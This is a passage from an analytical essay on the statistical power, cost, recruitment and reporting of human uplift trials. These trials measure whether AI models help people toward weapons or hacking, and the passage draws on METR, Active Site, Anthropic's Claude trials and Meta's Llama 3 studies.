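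The radiological retest needs similar caution. With 35 people who had the model from the start and 85 who did not, a measured gain had to reach about 0.6 standard deviations to be significant if the correction covered all the measures in that domain. When only gains that large reach significance, those that do tend to be overestimates, because chance inflated some of them. Even an unchanged model could therefore fall below the thresholds in a second study. The safety measures may well have worked, but a direct estimate of how much the model's effect fell would be stronger evidence of this than a retest that no longer exceeds the thresholds.

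## Recruiting participants and paying for experts

Researchers who need hundreds or thousands of participants have to find them, pay them and often pay experts to grade their work. Few teams have managed this. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners in July and August 2025 and discussed 16 uplift studies with them. The samples ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and only three studies had more than 1,000. A simple two-arm trial needs about 3,140 people in all to detect a *d* of 0.1, so at most three of the 16 could have done it. (The calculations here use the same power and significance level as before.)

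Most of the studies recruited whoever the researchers could reach, through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches. The interviewers also had trouble recruiting. Only 16 of the 53 experts they approached took part, and only one of those 16 worked for an AI company. Three of the 16 studies will probably stay unpublished for commercial or security reasons. Studies run inside AI companies may therefore look different from these.

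### Students in place of attackers and lawyers

Researchers who study misuse cannot recruit the malicious or highly capable attackers they worry about, so they use students, professionals or subject experts, whose motives and constraints differ from an attacker's. In other fields the right people are available but cost too much. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a study of AI in legal work had used law students because "lawyers' time at law firms is pretty costly".

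Using stand-ins for would-be attackers can make an effect harder to detect as well as harder to interpret. Suppose a model helps only people who keep going after repeated failures. If only half of a group of paid students are that persistent, the average gain is halved and the trial needs about four times as many people to detect it. The trial can also overestimate the gain for would-be attackers, because students may learn faster from a model than many of them.

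Higher pay might make students more persistent, but only up to a point. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, which reports the Los Alamos pilot, warns that pay should not be so high that it is coercive, and that it may attract people who care mainly about the money. The paper expects most studies of this kind to rely on college students.

### From 7,000 invitations to 527 participants

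For the Amazon study, Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people, partly through professors, university mailing lists and social media. More than 2,000 registered, and the usable sample was 527, about one in 13 of those invited. One reason for the losses was that participants needed some scientific training but not much. The biological part required at least one relevant college-level course and excluded anyone who had finished a degree in the subject. Staff checked every registrant by hand.

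The participants were split across four domains with three groups each, so no group had more than 49 people. A two-arm trial in a single domain would need 786 people to detect a *d* of 0.2. Recruiting them at Amazon's rate would take about 10,400 invitations, and probably more, because recruiters tend to try the most promising lists first.

Each new participant also makes more work for the graders. The study produced about 700 plans, counting revised versions. Two technical and two operational experts graded each plan, for a total of at least 2,800 assessments. If each assessment took an hour and cost $150 (both figures are hypothetical), grading would have cost at least $420,000.

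Finding enough graders could be harder than paying them. Technical experts generally needed a doctorate in the field, either completed or at an advanced stage, direct expertise in the relevant weapons or, for the radiological and nuclear plans, decades of technical work around reactors. Amazon's 12 technical experts in biology each had about 31 plans to assess, not counting extra assessments after disagreements. In a trial of 786 people, the same 12 experts would each have had 131.

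When graders are scarcer than participants, it may be better to use fewer graders per plan. In the earlier example of a six-mark gain, with an intraclass correlation of 0.70, adding a second grader for each plan reduces the number of participants needed by 26 per arm but raises the number of assessments per arm from 175 to 298. Researchers still need two graders for some plans to measure how much graders disagree.

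Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that relying on experts limits how far their method can scale. They suggest that AI systems could give preliminary scores for experts to check, but only after careful comparison with grading by people alone.

### A laboratory pilot with ten people

Hands-on studies are harder to staff than written ones. Hong and colleagues report that before the Active Site trial, the few public studies of laboratory work were short or had no more than ten participants. One of these, the Los Alamos pilot, had ten participants, all employees of the national laboratory with no experience of biological laboratory work. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. They attempted a common laboratory procedure that took about three days, and those who failed could try again.

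On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. After second attempts, four people with AI and three without it had done so. Laboratory tests confirmed that three people with AI and two without it had made the intended product. Staff gave brief guidance to anyone who was stuck, which may have narrowed the gap between the groups.

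Chance could easily produce such differences. If AI had no effect, random assignment would put at least three of the four first-attempt successes in the AI arm about 26 per cent of the time. With one success in the control arm, the result could have been significant only if all five people with AI had succeeded.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes its study as underpowered and the results as "consistent with skills-based uplift". It goes further and argues that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies" because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too hard to measure. It recommends that researchers instead record in detail where people go wrong and how they use the AI.

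Ten people can provide useful observations of this kind. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with video and audio, whose instructions often mentioned a red button that the equipment did not have. Participants in the final version of the study complained that o1's long answers slowed them down. A developer could learn from both problems without a significance test.

When people differ widely, a study should recruit more of them and still estimate the size of the effect. A government deciding whether a model is too dangerous needs to know roughly how many more people could succeed with it. Close observation of five people using AI provides little information about that. If one user in ten could succeed only with AI, a group of five would include no such person 59 per cent of the time.

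The pilot paper favours larger studies where they are possible. Its rule of thumb is that the AI arm should have about as many people as one divided by the probability that an attacker would give up after a failed attempt. For a very determined attacker, with a 1 per cent chance of giving up, that means at least 100 people. This size is meant to catch successes that happen about 1 per cent of the time, but with 100 people the chance of seeing even one is only 63 per cent. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes 299 people. A single success would also not show that the person needed the AI.

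### What a trial of 3,000 people would cost

Righetti, a senior author on the Active Site trial, wrote in a METR post on its lessons that the trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 for each of the 153 participants. At that rate, a trial of about 3,000 people, large enough to detect the 1.42-fold gain discussed earlier, would cost $37 million.

This estimate is too high if some costs are fixed, meaning they do not rise with the number of participants. A team has to design the tasks and obtain ethical approval whether 150 people take part or 3,000. Righetti says most of the costs are fixed. The table shows how the estimate changes with the fixed share of the original $1.9 million.

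| Fixed share of the original cost | Cost of each additional participant | Total for 3,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | $12,400 | $37 million |
| 50 per cent | $6,200 | $20 million |
| 75 per cent | $3,100 | $11 million |

The fixed share can hardly have been much above 75 per cent, and may well have been lower. The trial's sessions totalled 156 hours per person. At a hypothetical wage of $20 an hour, pay alone comes to about $3,100 per participant, which leaves nothing for materials. Righetti's example of a cheap addition is another AI model for existing participants, not more participants.

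Some fixed costs would also rise in a trial this large. Three thousand people is about 20 times the number in the original trial, so the organisers would have to equip and supervise more laboratories or run many rounds in the same one. A total of $15 million to $25 million seems more realistic than either end of the table, but this is a rough guess.

That is a lot of money for a research group but little compared with the possible harm. In Righetti's earlier scenario, AI added roughly $100 billion a year in expected damage. Benchmarks are not always cheaper than Active Site's trial. Righetti estimates that a leading virology benchmark cost $0.4 million and that LAB-Bench, a broader biology benchmark, cost $2.9 million.

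### Skilled staff and scarce experts

Righetti thinks a shortage of talented staff, especially people good at running operations, is a bigger barrier than money. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year. Before it could start, they had to design and pilot the tasks, obtain ethical approval and recruit participants. In the METR post, Righetti suggests that AI companies could pool money for more trials or that government institutes could run them.

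The same post advertises jobs at Active Site, so Righetti had a reason to stress staffing. But the interviews by Paskov and colleagues offer some independent support. Ten of their 16 practitioners had worked on only one uplift study, and people interviewed later often recommended experts who were already on the list, which suggests that few people have run such a study more than once.

For trials with novices, Righetti is probably right. Active Site enrolled its participants after advertising around one city, and a larger team could advertise in several. For trials with experts, the number of suitable people may limit the size of the trial. Righetti expects expert teams to be harder to recruit than novices, and he expects success to be harder to define when the task is original research.

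A pool of experts can shrink quickly during recruitment. For a trial with software developers, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, looked for regular contributors to large, public software projects. They searched the 250 most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, other AI-related projects, professional networks and online forums, and paid participants $150 an hour. Fifty-one developers filled in the interest form, about 20 were suitable and available, and 16 remained after several dropped out.

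Those 16 people spent roughly 490 hours on the study's tasks. Even with five more hours each for calls and other overheads, their pay comes to less than $90,000, so wages probably didn't keep the sample small.

Some specialties have too few experts for a large enough trial, regardless of money or staff. If only 300 people in the world had a particular skill and all of them joined a two-arm trial, the minimum detectable *d* would still be 0.32. The graders would need at least as much expertise, so they would have to come from the same 300 people.

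Money matters more when the participants are experts. At $150 an hour, the 156 hours scheduled in the Active Site trial would cost $23,400 per person in wages alone, nearly twice what the trial spent in total on each participant.

Employers can recruit participants more easily because they can ask their own staff. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, ran a trial with 96 full-time software engineers at Google. They estimated that AI reduced the time spent on a complex task by about 21 per cent. The effect was significant, but even with this access to participants, they got a confidence interval that they describe as large.

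### Developers who would not work without AI

Becker and colleagues got more data from their small sample by randomly assigning tasks instead of people. Sixteen developers contributed 246 real tasks from their own projects, averaging two hours each, and a simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI for each one.

Tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Becker and colleagues stress that the result applies to experienced people working on code they know well, with early-2025 tools.

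METR, which ran the trial, began a larger one with newer tools in August 2025. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the original study, and more than 800 tasks. In a February update, METR (2026) said the data were an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI, mainly because more developers were declining to take part as they did not want to do half their work without AI.

In a survey, 30 to 50 per cent of those who did take part said they had not submitted certain tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

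METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It concluded from interviews and surveys that developers refused mainly because they had come to expect more from AI, and that the lower pay probably contributed. Both changed between the two trials, so the results cannot show how much each mattered. METR is considering higher pay and shorter, more intensive experiments.

The returning developers took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Neither result was statistically significant, even with more than three times as many developers and tasks as in the first trial.

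### How selection biases an estimate

Missing tasks widen the confidence interval and can also bias the estimate, and a larger sample does not correct the bias. Suppose all tasks take equally long without AI, and AI saves 10 per cent of the time on 60 per cent of them and half the time on the rest. The average saving is 26 per cent. If developers withhold half of the tasks on which AI saves half the time, the average saving on the remaining tasks is 20 per cent.

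The number of tasks also falls by a fifth, which widens the confidence interval by about 12 per cent. If the interval now runs from 8 to 32 per cent, it is wide but includes the true saving of 26 per cent. With ten times as many tasks, it would run from about 16 to 24 per cent and exclude the true value, so the larger study would be more misleading despite looking more convincing.

Random assignment still gives a fair comparison for the tasks that developers submit, so the estimate is correct for those tasks but not for their work as a whole. But abandoned tasks can bias the comparison itself, just as dropouts can. METR reports that some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the unfinished tasks were the slowest ones, the study would underestimate the benefit of AI.

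METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup. The refusals and withheld tasks plausibly did lower the estimates, because they probably removed the people and work that benefit most from AI. Other problems could have biased the estimates in either direction. Some developers said the quality of their work differed with and without AI, and some found it hard to record their time because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

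Assigning each developer to use AI on all tasks or none would remove the reason to withhold particular tasks. But METR expects that even more people would refuse to take part, and the design has less statistical power because differences between developers add noise.

Surveys avoid the problem of refusals because nobody has to give up AI. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, up from 1.3 times a year earlier. METR doubts that the gains are this large. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup, perhaps because they knew how much perceived and measured gains had differed before. Developers in the 2025 trial had misjudged even whether AI made them faster or slower.

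So far the evidence of widespread refusals comes from software, but scientists who use AI every day may be just as reluctant to spend weeks without it. A safety study would then lose the people who get the most out of a model and best represent a skilled attacker. It would underestimate the risk no matter how many other people took part.

### Trials that outlast release decisions

The Active Site sessions ran from late June to late August 2025, and four new frontier models came out during that time. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. According to Righetti, AI companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and its planned release.

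Even small laboratory studies take time. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* estimates that designing a protocol, obtaining approval, running the experiment and interpreting the results takes weeks to months, and concludes that this is not viable for every new release. A larger sample can take longer. If one laboratory handled 3,000 people in 20 consecutive rounds of eight weeks, the sessions alone would last more than three years.

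A developer with two weeks for a study can run a written exercise lasting a few hours, if the participants and graders are ready, but doesn't have time to test whether novices would learn to do laboratory work over two months. Tight schedules therefore favour small studies and tasks less like the physical work an attacker would have to do.

In the METR post, Righetti proposes running in-depth trials separately from model releases and using them to check the benchmarks that developers rely on at each release. If a trial finds that a released model is too helpful, the company can strengthen the safeguards. He accepts that this works only if the company can still change the safeguards and a few months of higher risk are tolerable. A company that has published a model's weights (the files needed to run it) cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

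## Comparing one model with another

By the time a trial ends, the developer often has a newer model to release and wants to know whether it helps people more than the last one. Answering this takes many more participants than finding out whether either model helps at all. Two successive models usually differ less from each other than either does from having no AI. If the developer tested them in separate trials, the comparison also contains the errors of both. (The worked examples are calculations with the same power and significance level as before.)

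### How the errors of two trials add up

If scores have a standard deviation of 1, a trial with *n* people per arm measures a model's benefit with a variance of 2/*n*. A later trial of a newer model, with its own control arm, measures that model's benefit with the same variance. The chance errors of the two trials are independent, so the difference between the two benefits has a variance of

2/n + 2/n = 4/n

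The difference between the two trials' results has twice the variance of either result, so detecting a difference of a given size takes twice as many people per arm in each trial. Halving the size of the difference quadruples the sample needed. If the gap between the models is half as large as the old model's benefit, each arm therefore needs 2 × 4 = 8 times as many people as in a single trial designed to detect that benefit.

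The comparison is much easier if both models have their own arm in a single trial, because the control arm drops out of the calculation:

(new − control) − (old − control) = new − old

Error now comes from two averages instead of four. The table shows the difference this makes if the old model raises scores by a *d* of 0.4 and the new one by 0.6.

| Question and design | People per arm | People in total |
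|---|---|---|
| Does the old model help? One trial with a control arm | 99 | 198 |
| Does the new model help more? Two separate trials | 785 | 3,140 |
| Does the new model help more? One trial with both models and a control arm | 393 | 1,179 |
| Does the new model help more? One trial with both models and no control arm | 393 | 786 |

The last design is the cheapest way to compare the models, but it cannot reveal how much either of them helps.

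A significant effect for one model and a nonsignificant effect for another do not show that the models differ, though readers sometimes assume they do. Suppose two trials with 50 people per arm find a *d* of 0.5 for one model and 0.3 for another. The first effect is significant (*p* = 0.01) and the second is not (*p* = 0.13), but the difference between them is 0.2 with a standard error of 0.28. If the two models were equally helpful, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time.

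### What else changes between trials

A developer could avoid some of the extra error by ignoring the control arms and comparing participants' average scores with the new and old models. But random assignment within each trial would not make the two trials comparable. If the second trial had more skilled participants or more lenient graders, the new model would look better than it was.

Subtracting each trial's control average removes differences that raise scores equally in both arms, but not differences that change how much a model helps, such as more time to use it or more practice with AI. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that the same people, retested six months later, would know language models better and perform differently. Control conditions also vary. Some studies allow only basic internet search, while others provide human experts or other software.

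Even the model may change during a trial. Another practitioner noticed that a public model began refusing more requests after an update, and could no longer access the earlier version. If an update reaches everyone in the AI arm at once, the comparison with the control arm can still be fair. But the trial then measures the effect of a changing system, so there is no single old model to compare with the new one.

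Larger samples do not solve this problem. Suppose that differences in participants, tasks and conditions make a model's true benefit vary from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 0.1. This variation alone gives the difference between two trials a standard deviation of about 0.14. Even with unlimited participants, an analysis that accounted for it would detect a gap of 0.2 between two models only about 29 per cent of the time.

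Researchers can rerun a benchmark on each new model at little cost, but a human trial needs new participants each time because the old ones have already practised the task. One practitioner complained that reviewers ask why a study did not include some other model, although a human study is not "a static benchmark that you can just rerun".

Comparing models from different companies is even harder. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) of Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, look at the biological risk tests of eight developers. They point out that nobody knows how OpenAI's o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, although they consider the two models about equally capable.

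### Changing baselines

Comparing each model only with the one before it can hide a large total change. A practitioner described this to Paskov and colleagues as a "boiling frog" problem. Suppose 10 per cent of people succeed at a task without AI, and three successive models raise the rate to 15, 20 and 25 per cent. A trial needs 1,091 people per arm to detect the rise from the second model to the third, but only 97 per arm to detect the rise from no AI to the third model.

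Anthropic tries to avoid the problem by measuring uplift relative to what people could achieve with the tools of 2023. The total gain since then is easier to detect, and it is what matters for deciding whether the risk has become too high. However, it does not measure how much a new model adds to the help people can already get from older ones, which a developer would need to know to judge whether withholding the new model would make much difference.

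A 2023 baseline is also hard to reproduce. Researchers can block AI tools, but they cannot recruit people who have never used them to learn about a subject, or restore the internet as it was in 2023. Using old control data instead would reintroduce all the differences between trials.

### Anthropic's trials of three Claude models

Anthropic has published enough about its trials to allow a rough comparison between models. In the first half of 2025 it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then Claude Sonnet 4 and the more capable Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control groups had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

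Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its own employees and with outside participants from Sepal AI, and allowed them 12 hours over two days. For the Claude 4 models, it used groups of eight to ten outside participants.

| Model and participants | Average score without the model | Average score with the model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, outside participants | 24% ± 9% | 50% ± 21% | about 2.1 |
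| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic employees | 27% ± 9% | 57% ± 20% | about 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% ± 13% | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 25% ± 13% | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic judged these ratios against two thresholds from its analysis of the threat. A ratio of 2.8 or less would mean the risk was acceptable, and 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. Anthropic originally intended the thresholds for realistic trials, and adopted similar ones for written plans to be cautious. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had also registered that an average score of 80 per cent would be a sign of dangerous capability.

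Ho and Berg found the thresholds hard to interpret because nobody outside Anthropic could tell where they came from. They also noted that the upper threshold, five times the control group's 25 per cent, would be 125 per cent. If scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, no model could have reached it, however dangerous. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking* welcomed the numbers but asked why they were missing from Anthropic's safety policy, which left the exact threshold undefined.

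The ratios also compare average marks rather than chances of success. Every participant in the Claude 4 trial made at least one critical error, so by a strict standard nobody succeeded, with or without AI. The ratios also depend on how the rubric awards marks. If the graders had given everyone ten extra points for an easy step, Opus 4's ratio would have fallen from about 2.5 to 2.1 (73/35), even though the model would have helped just as much.

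### How precise the Claude 4 results are

Anthropic does not define the ± figures. They could be standard deviations of individual scores or the half-widths of 95 per cent confidence intervals, but they are unlikely to be standard errors. With nine people, a standard error of 13 points would mean a standard deviation of 39. For scores from 0 to 100 with an average of 25, a standard deviation that large would require almost everyone to score close to 0 or 100.

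The table gives approximate 95 per cent confidence intervals for both plausible meanings. The calculation assumes nine people per group, random assignment and independent results, and uses a logarithmic scale for the ratios. With groups this small, exact intervals would be somewhat wider.

| Meaning of ± | Ratio for Opus 4 | Ratio for Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 score minus Sonnet 4 score |
|---|---|---|---|
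| Standard deviation | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 | 10 to 32 points |
| Half-width of a 95 per cent interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.95 to 3.0 | 4 to 38 points |

Whether the ± figures are standard deviations or half-widths, Opus 4 helped participants, and its true ratio could have been well above or well below the 2.8 threshold. Sonnet 4's true ratio was below the threshold if the figures are standard deviations, but may not have been if they are half-widths.

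Opus 4 also probably helped more than Sonnet 4, since neither interval for the difference includes zero. The difference was detectable in such small groups only because it was very large, at more than one standard deviation, and because the models shared a control group. If each model had been tested in a separate trial with its own control group, the wider interval in the last column would have included zero, running from −4 to 46 points. But the gap between the released models may have been smaller, because Anthropic tested an early version of Sonnet 4 that it thought was probably less capable than the released one.

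The comparison between Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is much weaker because it relies on two separate trials. Deloitte updated its rubric between them, and under the new version Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio fell from about 2.1 to 1.53. That drop is larger than the gap between Opus 4's ratio and the 2.8 threshold.

On the new rubric, Opus 4's ratio was 1.65 times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic gives no margins of error for the revised score. If the margins were proportionally the same as in the original trial with outside participants, and all the ± figures are half-widths, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 1.65 figure runs from about 0.75 to 3.7. The trials alone are therefore compatible with Opus 4 being much more helpful or slightly less helpful than its predecessor.

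Comparisons with older research are even looser. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) calls the Claude 4 results an important update to RAND's earlier red-team study, which found no significant difference, and notes that models had improved substantially since 2023. But the trials also differed in the time allowed and the models' safeguards, and RAND's was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, so comparing the two results does not measure how much the models improved.

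Anthropic's 2024 laboratory pilot provides no better starting point. It had eight participants and found no evidence of uplift, but even those with only the internet did surprisingly well, which left little room for AI to help.

### The safeguards decision of May 2025

Anthropic's policy ties safeguards to AI Safety Levels (ASL). The company had released all its earlier models under ASL-2, which includes training them to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 adds automated filters for weapons-related conversations and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. ASL-3 is meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

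Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was in the range that Anthropic had called acceptable, but Anthropic thought it too close to 2.8 to rule out the need for ASL-3. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that Anthropic's policy requires the stronger safeguards unless the company has determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed these safeguards, and wrote that it might remove them if further tests were reassuring.

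The uplift trial was only part of the evidence. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one long virology task it carried out by itself, above the 0.80 Anthropic had set as a sign of dangerous capability, and 0.72 on another. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists thought the model substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon. But it outperformed experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and far short of the threshold of 27.

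In its full report on the decision, Anthropic said the reason was Opus 4's "clearly superior performance" to Claude 3.7 Sonnet on key tests. That description is too strong for the uplift trials but more reasonable for the virology tasks, on which Anthropic could run both models.

A comparison between models can be a good reason to stop assuming that a new model is safe, even if it is too weak to prove that the model is dangerous. Anthropic had cleared Claude 3.7 Sonnet under ASL-2 while warning that its next model might well need ASL-3. Once Opus 4 looked more capable, that clearance no longer applied to it. Ho and Berg similarly thought that the existing tests provided no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but that Anthropic was largely justified because the tests could not rule this out.

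### Acting when a danger cannot be ruled out

A strict precautionary rule would clear a model only if the whole confidence interval for its benefit were below the threshold. Small trials have wide intervals, so under this rule they make safeguards more likely, and a developer that wants to avoid safeguards has a reason to run a larger trial. If a significant result is required before anyone acts, small trials instead make release more likely, because they rarely detect anything.

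If the ± figures are half-widths, a model tested with groups of nine could pass under this rule only if its measured ratio were below about 1.6. Sonnet 4, at 1.70, would have failed. Anthropic relied on judgement about how close each measured ratio was to the threshold rather than applying such a rule.

With larger groups, Anthropic could have cleared Sonnet 4 under the strict rule. If the model's true ratio was 1.70, about 25 people per group would have given the trial an 80 per cent chance of ruling out 2.8. If Opus 4's true ratio was 2.53, the same chance would have required about 560 people per group, so no realistic trial can clear a model that is only just below a threshold.

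One objection to a rule like this is that it makes the trial's result matter little, and it is hard to justify using a trial to guide a decision that no likely result would change. Opus 4 got the stronger safeguards even though its ratio was below the published limit. Anthropic had been preparing those safeguards since before it tested the model, and it describes its decision to use them as proactive and made in the lead-up to the release. If the trial had found a lower ratio, the virology tasks and the specialists' concerns might still have led to the same decision.

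The objection is probably right about Opus 4, but less so about Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 had a lower ratio in the same trial and kept the weaker safeguards, which would have been hard to defend if its ratio had been as high as Opus 4's. Trial results can also guide later work, for instance by showing which mistakes people still make with a model's help.

The case for precaution also depends on how burdensome the precautions are. Anthropic designed the ASL-3 filters to block a narrow class of requests, and expected them to add moderate computing costs and occasionally affect legitimate users. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that ASL-3 proved feasible overall and that the company has kept improving the safeguards since May 2025. If precaution had required withholding the model, a more precise trial would have been much more valuable.

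### Trials of newer Claude models

Anthropic later changed the task, so its newer trials are hard to compare with those of early 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 lists a virology trial for the next threshold, ASL-4, and no longer lists the planning trial for novices. For Claude Mythos Preview, released in 2026, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to write a laboratory protocol. Graders counted how many of 18 possible critical failures each protocol contained, so lower scores were better.

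| Group | People | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |

The Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 groups shared a control group of six people, while the earlier trial had its own control group of 11. Anthropic reports that people with Mythos Preview did significantly better than the shared control group, and better on average than people with Opus 4.6. The text of the system card gives no confidence intervals for the averages.

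The Opus 4.6 group averaged one more failure than the group using the older Opus 4.5, which could mean that Opus 4.6 was less helpful. But Anthropic cautions that conditions differed. Everyone had 16 hours for the work, but the Opus 4.5 group could spread them over four days and the others over only three. The difference could also be due to chance. If the number of failures had a standard deviation of two in every group, which is a guess, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from 0.8 fewer failures with Opus 4.6 to 2.8 more.

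Under the same assumption, testing two models in one trial allows a more precise comparison than testing them in separate trials. People with Mythos Preview made 2.3 fewer critical failures than people with Opus 4.6 in the same trial, with an interval from 0.6 to 4.0 fewer. They made 1.3 fewer than people with Opus 4.5 in the earlier trial. Even if both control groups had the same average, allowing for the uncertainty in each average would give an interval from 3.9 fewer to 1.3 more.

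In another exercise, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Anthropic would have been concerned if even one plan had been workable, substantially improved by the model and distinguishable from earlier models' results. Graders found no plan both highly improved and likely to succeed, and judged the overall results consistent with those of earlier models. But, as with the Los Alamos pilot, a study this small could easily miss a benefit that only a few users would get.

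By then Anthropic had replaced the ASL thresholds for these weapons with one for known chemical and biological weapons and another for novel weapons that could do far more damage. It applied safeguards for known weapons to Mythos Preview but concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel ones. It reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5, but called it "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Unlike in May 2025, doubt did not lead the company to treat the threshold as crossed.

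*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, agrees that the model probably had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. It objects that the conclusion relies too much on the subjective judgements of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. It calls for more experts and for checks by outsiders.

Developers can also reassure people by comparing a new model with an older one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, an earlier release. Benchmarks can support a claim about general capability, but to show that a new model gives people no more dangerous help than an old one, an uplift trial has to rule out a meaningful increase. If the two models were equally helpful, a single trial that tested both would need about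 393 people per arm to have an 80 per cent chance of ruling out an increase of 0.2 standard deviations. Separate trials would need about 785 per arm.

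## How an inconclusive result becomes a published conclusion

Few people who rely on an uplift study read all of it. Most see the abstract, a developer's safety report or a news story, and the warning that the study was too small tends to disappear along the way. "We could not tell" then becomes "there is no effect", even if every published number is correct. (The worked examples are again calculations, with the same power and significance level as before unless stated otherwise.)

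The medical statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland described this error in a 1995 note in the *British Medical Journal* called "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". They objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference. The word implies that the trial has shown two treatments to be equally good, when usually it has only failed to show that one is better. This mistake can lead doctors to give up a useful treatment, and in an uplift study it can lead a developer to release a model that helps attackers.

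Their title does not hold for every study. A null result is good evidence against any effect that the study would almost certainly have detected, but summaries often leave out how large such an effect would have to be.

### Meta's tests of Llama 3

In their safety reports, developers often base a judgement about risk directly on a non-significant result. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta described two uplift studies of models whose weights it was publishing. In the first, 62 internal volunteers, half of whom had experience in offensive security, attempted hacking challenges. Each volunteer tried one challenge with only the internet, then a second of similar difficulty with both the internet and Llama 3. Meta reported "insignificant uplift" for both the experienced and the inexperienced volunteers.

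"Insignificant" can mean only that a result failed a statistical test, but many readers will take it to mean that the effect is too small to matter. With 31 people in each group, the study could reliably detect an average improvement only if it was at least half the standard deviation of people's individual changes. Because the challenges came in a fixed order, a harder second challenge could also have hidden a real benefit, or practice on the first could have produced a false one.

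In the second study, pairs of participants had six hours to plan a fictional chemical or biological attack, with or without Llama 3. Meta found no significant uplift and, after consulting experts, judged that releasing the models carried a low risk of increasing the danger of such attacks. The paper mentions a power analysis but does not give the smallest effect the study could have detected, so readers cannot tell how strongly the experiment supports that judgement. Any mistake would have been hard to correct, because Meta was publishing the weights.

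The cybersecurity trial that RAND ran for the UK institute was larger, with 157 participants. A trial of that size with two equal arms can reliably detect a rise in the success rate from 20 to 40 per cent, but has only a 31 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 30 per cent. So even at this size, a non-significant result would not rule out that the model had raised the success rate by half.

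### How readers received the Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that their trial was "underpowered to detect significant effects", but their abstract leaves this out. For the main outcome, the abstract gives the two success rates and a *p*-value but no confidence interval. It concludes that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex laboratory procedures but "were associated with a modest performance benefit".

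The first half of that conclusion holds when the effect is measured in percentage points, but the data are still consistent with AI having more than doubled the success rate. The second half relies on the pooled analysis and the counts of intermediate steps, which make a benefit likely but do not establish it.

Active Site was more careful in its summary for general readers. It wrote that the data suggest "with some confidence" that the models did not have a large effect, and that measuring the effect precisely would take a larger sample.

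Some newspaper coverage omitted that caveat. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported that AI models "provided no significant uplift" and presented the trial as a sign that they still needed to improve as laboratory assistants. The article gives the number of people who succeeded in each arm, but no confidence interval or warning about the sample size.

The trial's two senior authors stressed different lessons in the same article. Joe Torres said the findings should temper concerns about people with no scientific background, partly because the models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". That reason does not depend on comparing the arms. Luca Righetti warned against dismissing the fact that some novices had succeeded at all. His warning is reasonable, but five of the nine who succeeded had only the internet, so it is mostly about what novices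 can do rather than about AI. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought that people with advanced biology degrees might gain more, but the trial could not test this because it recruited only novices.

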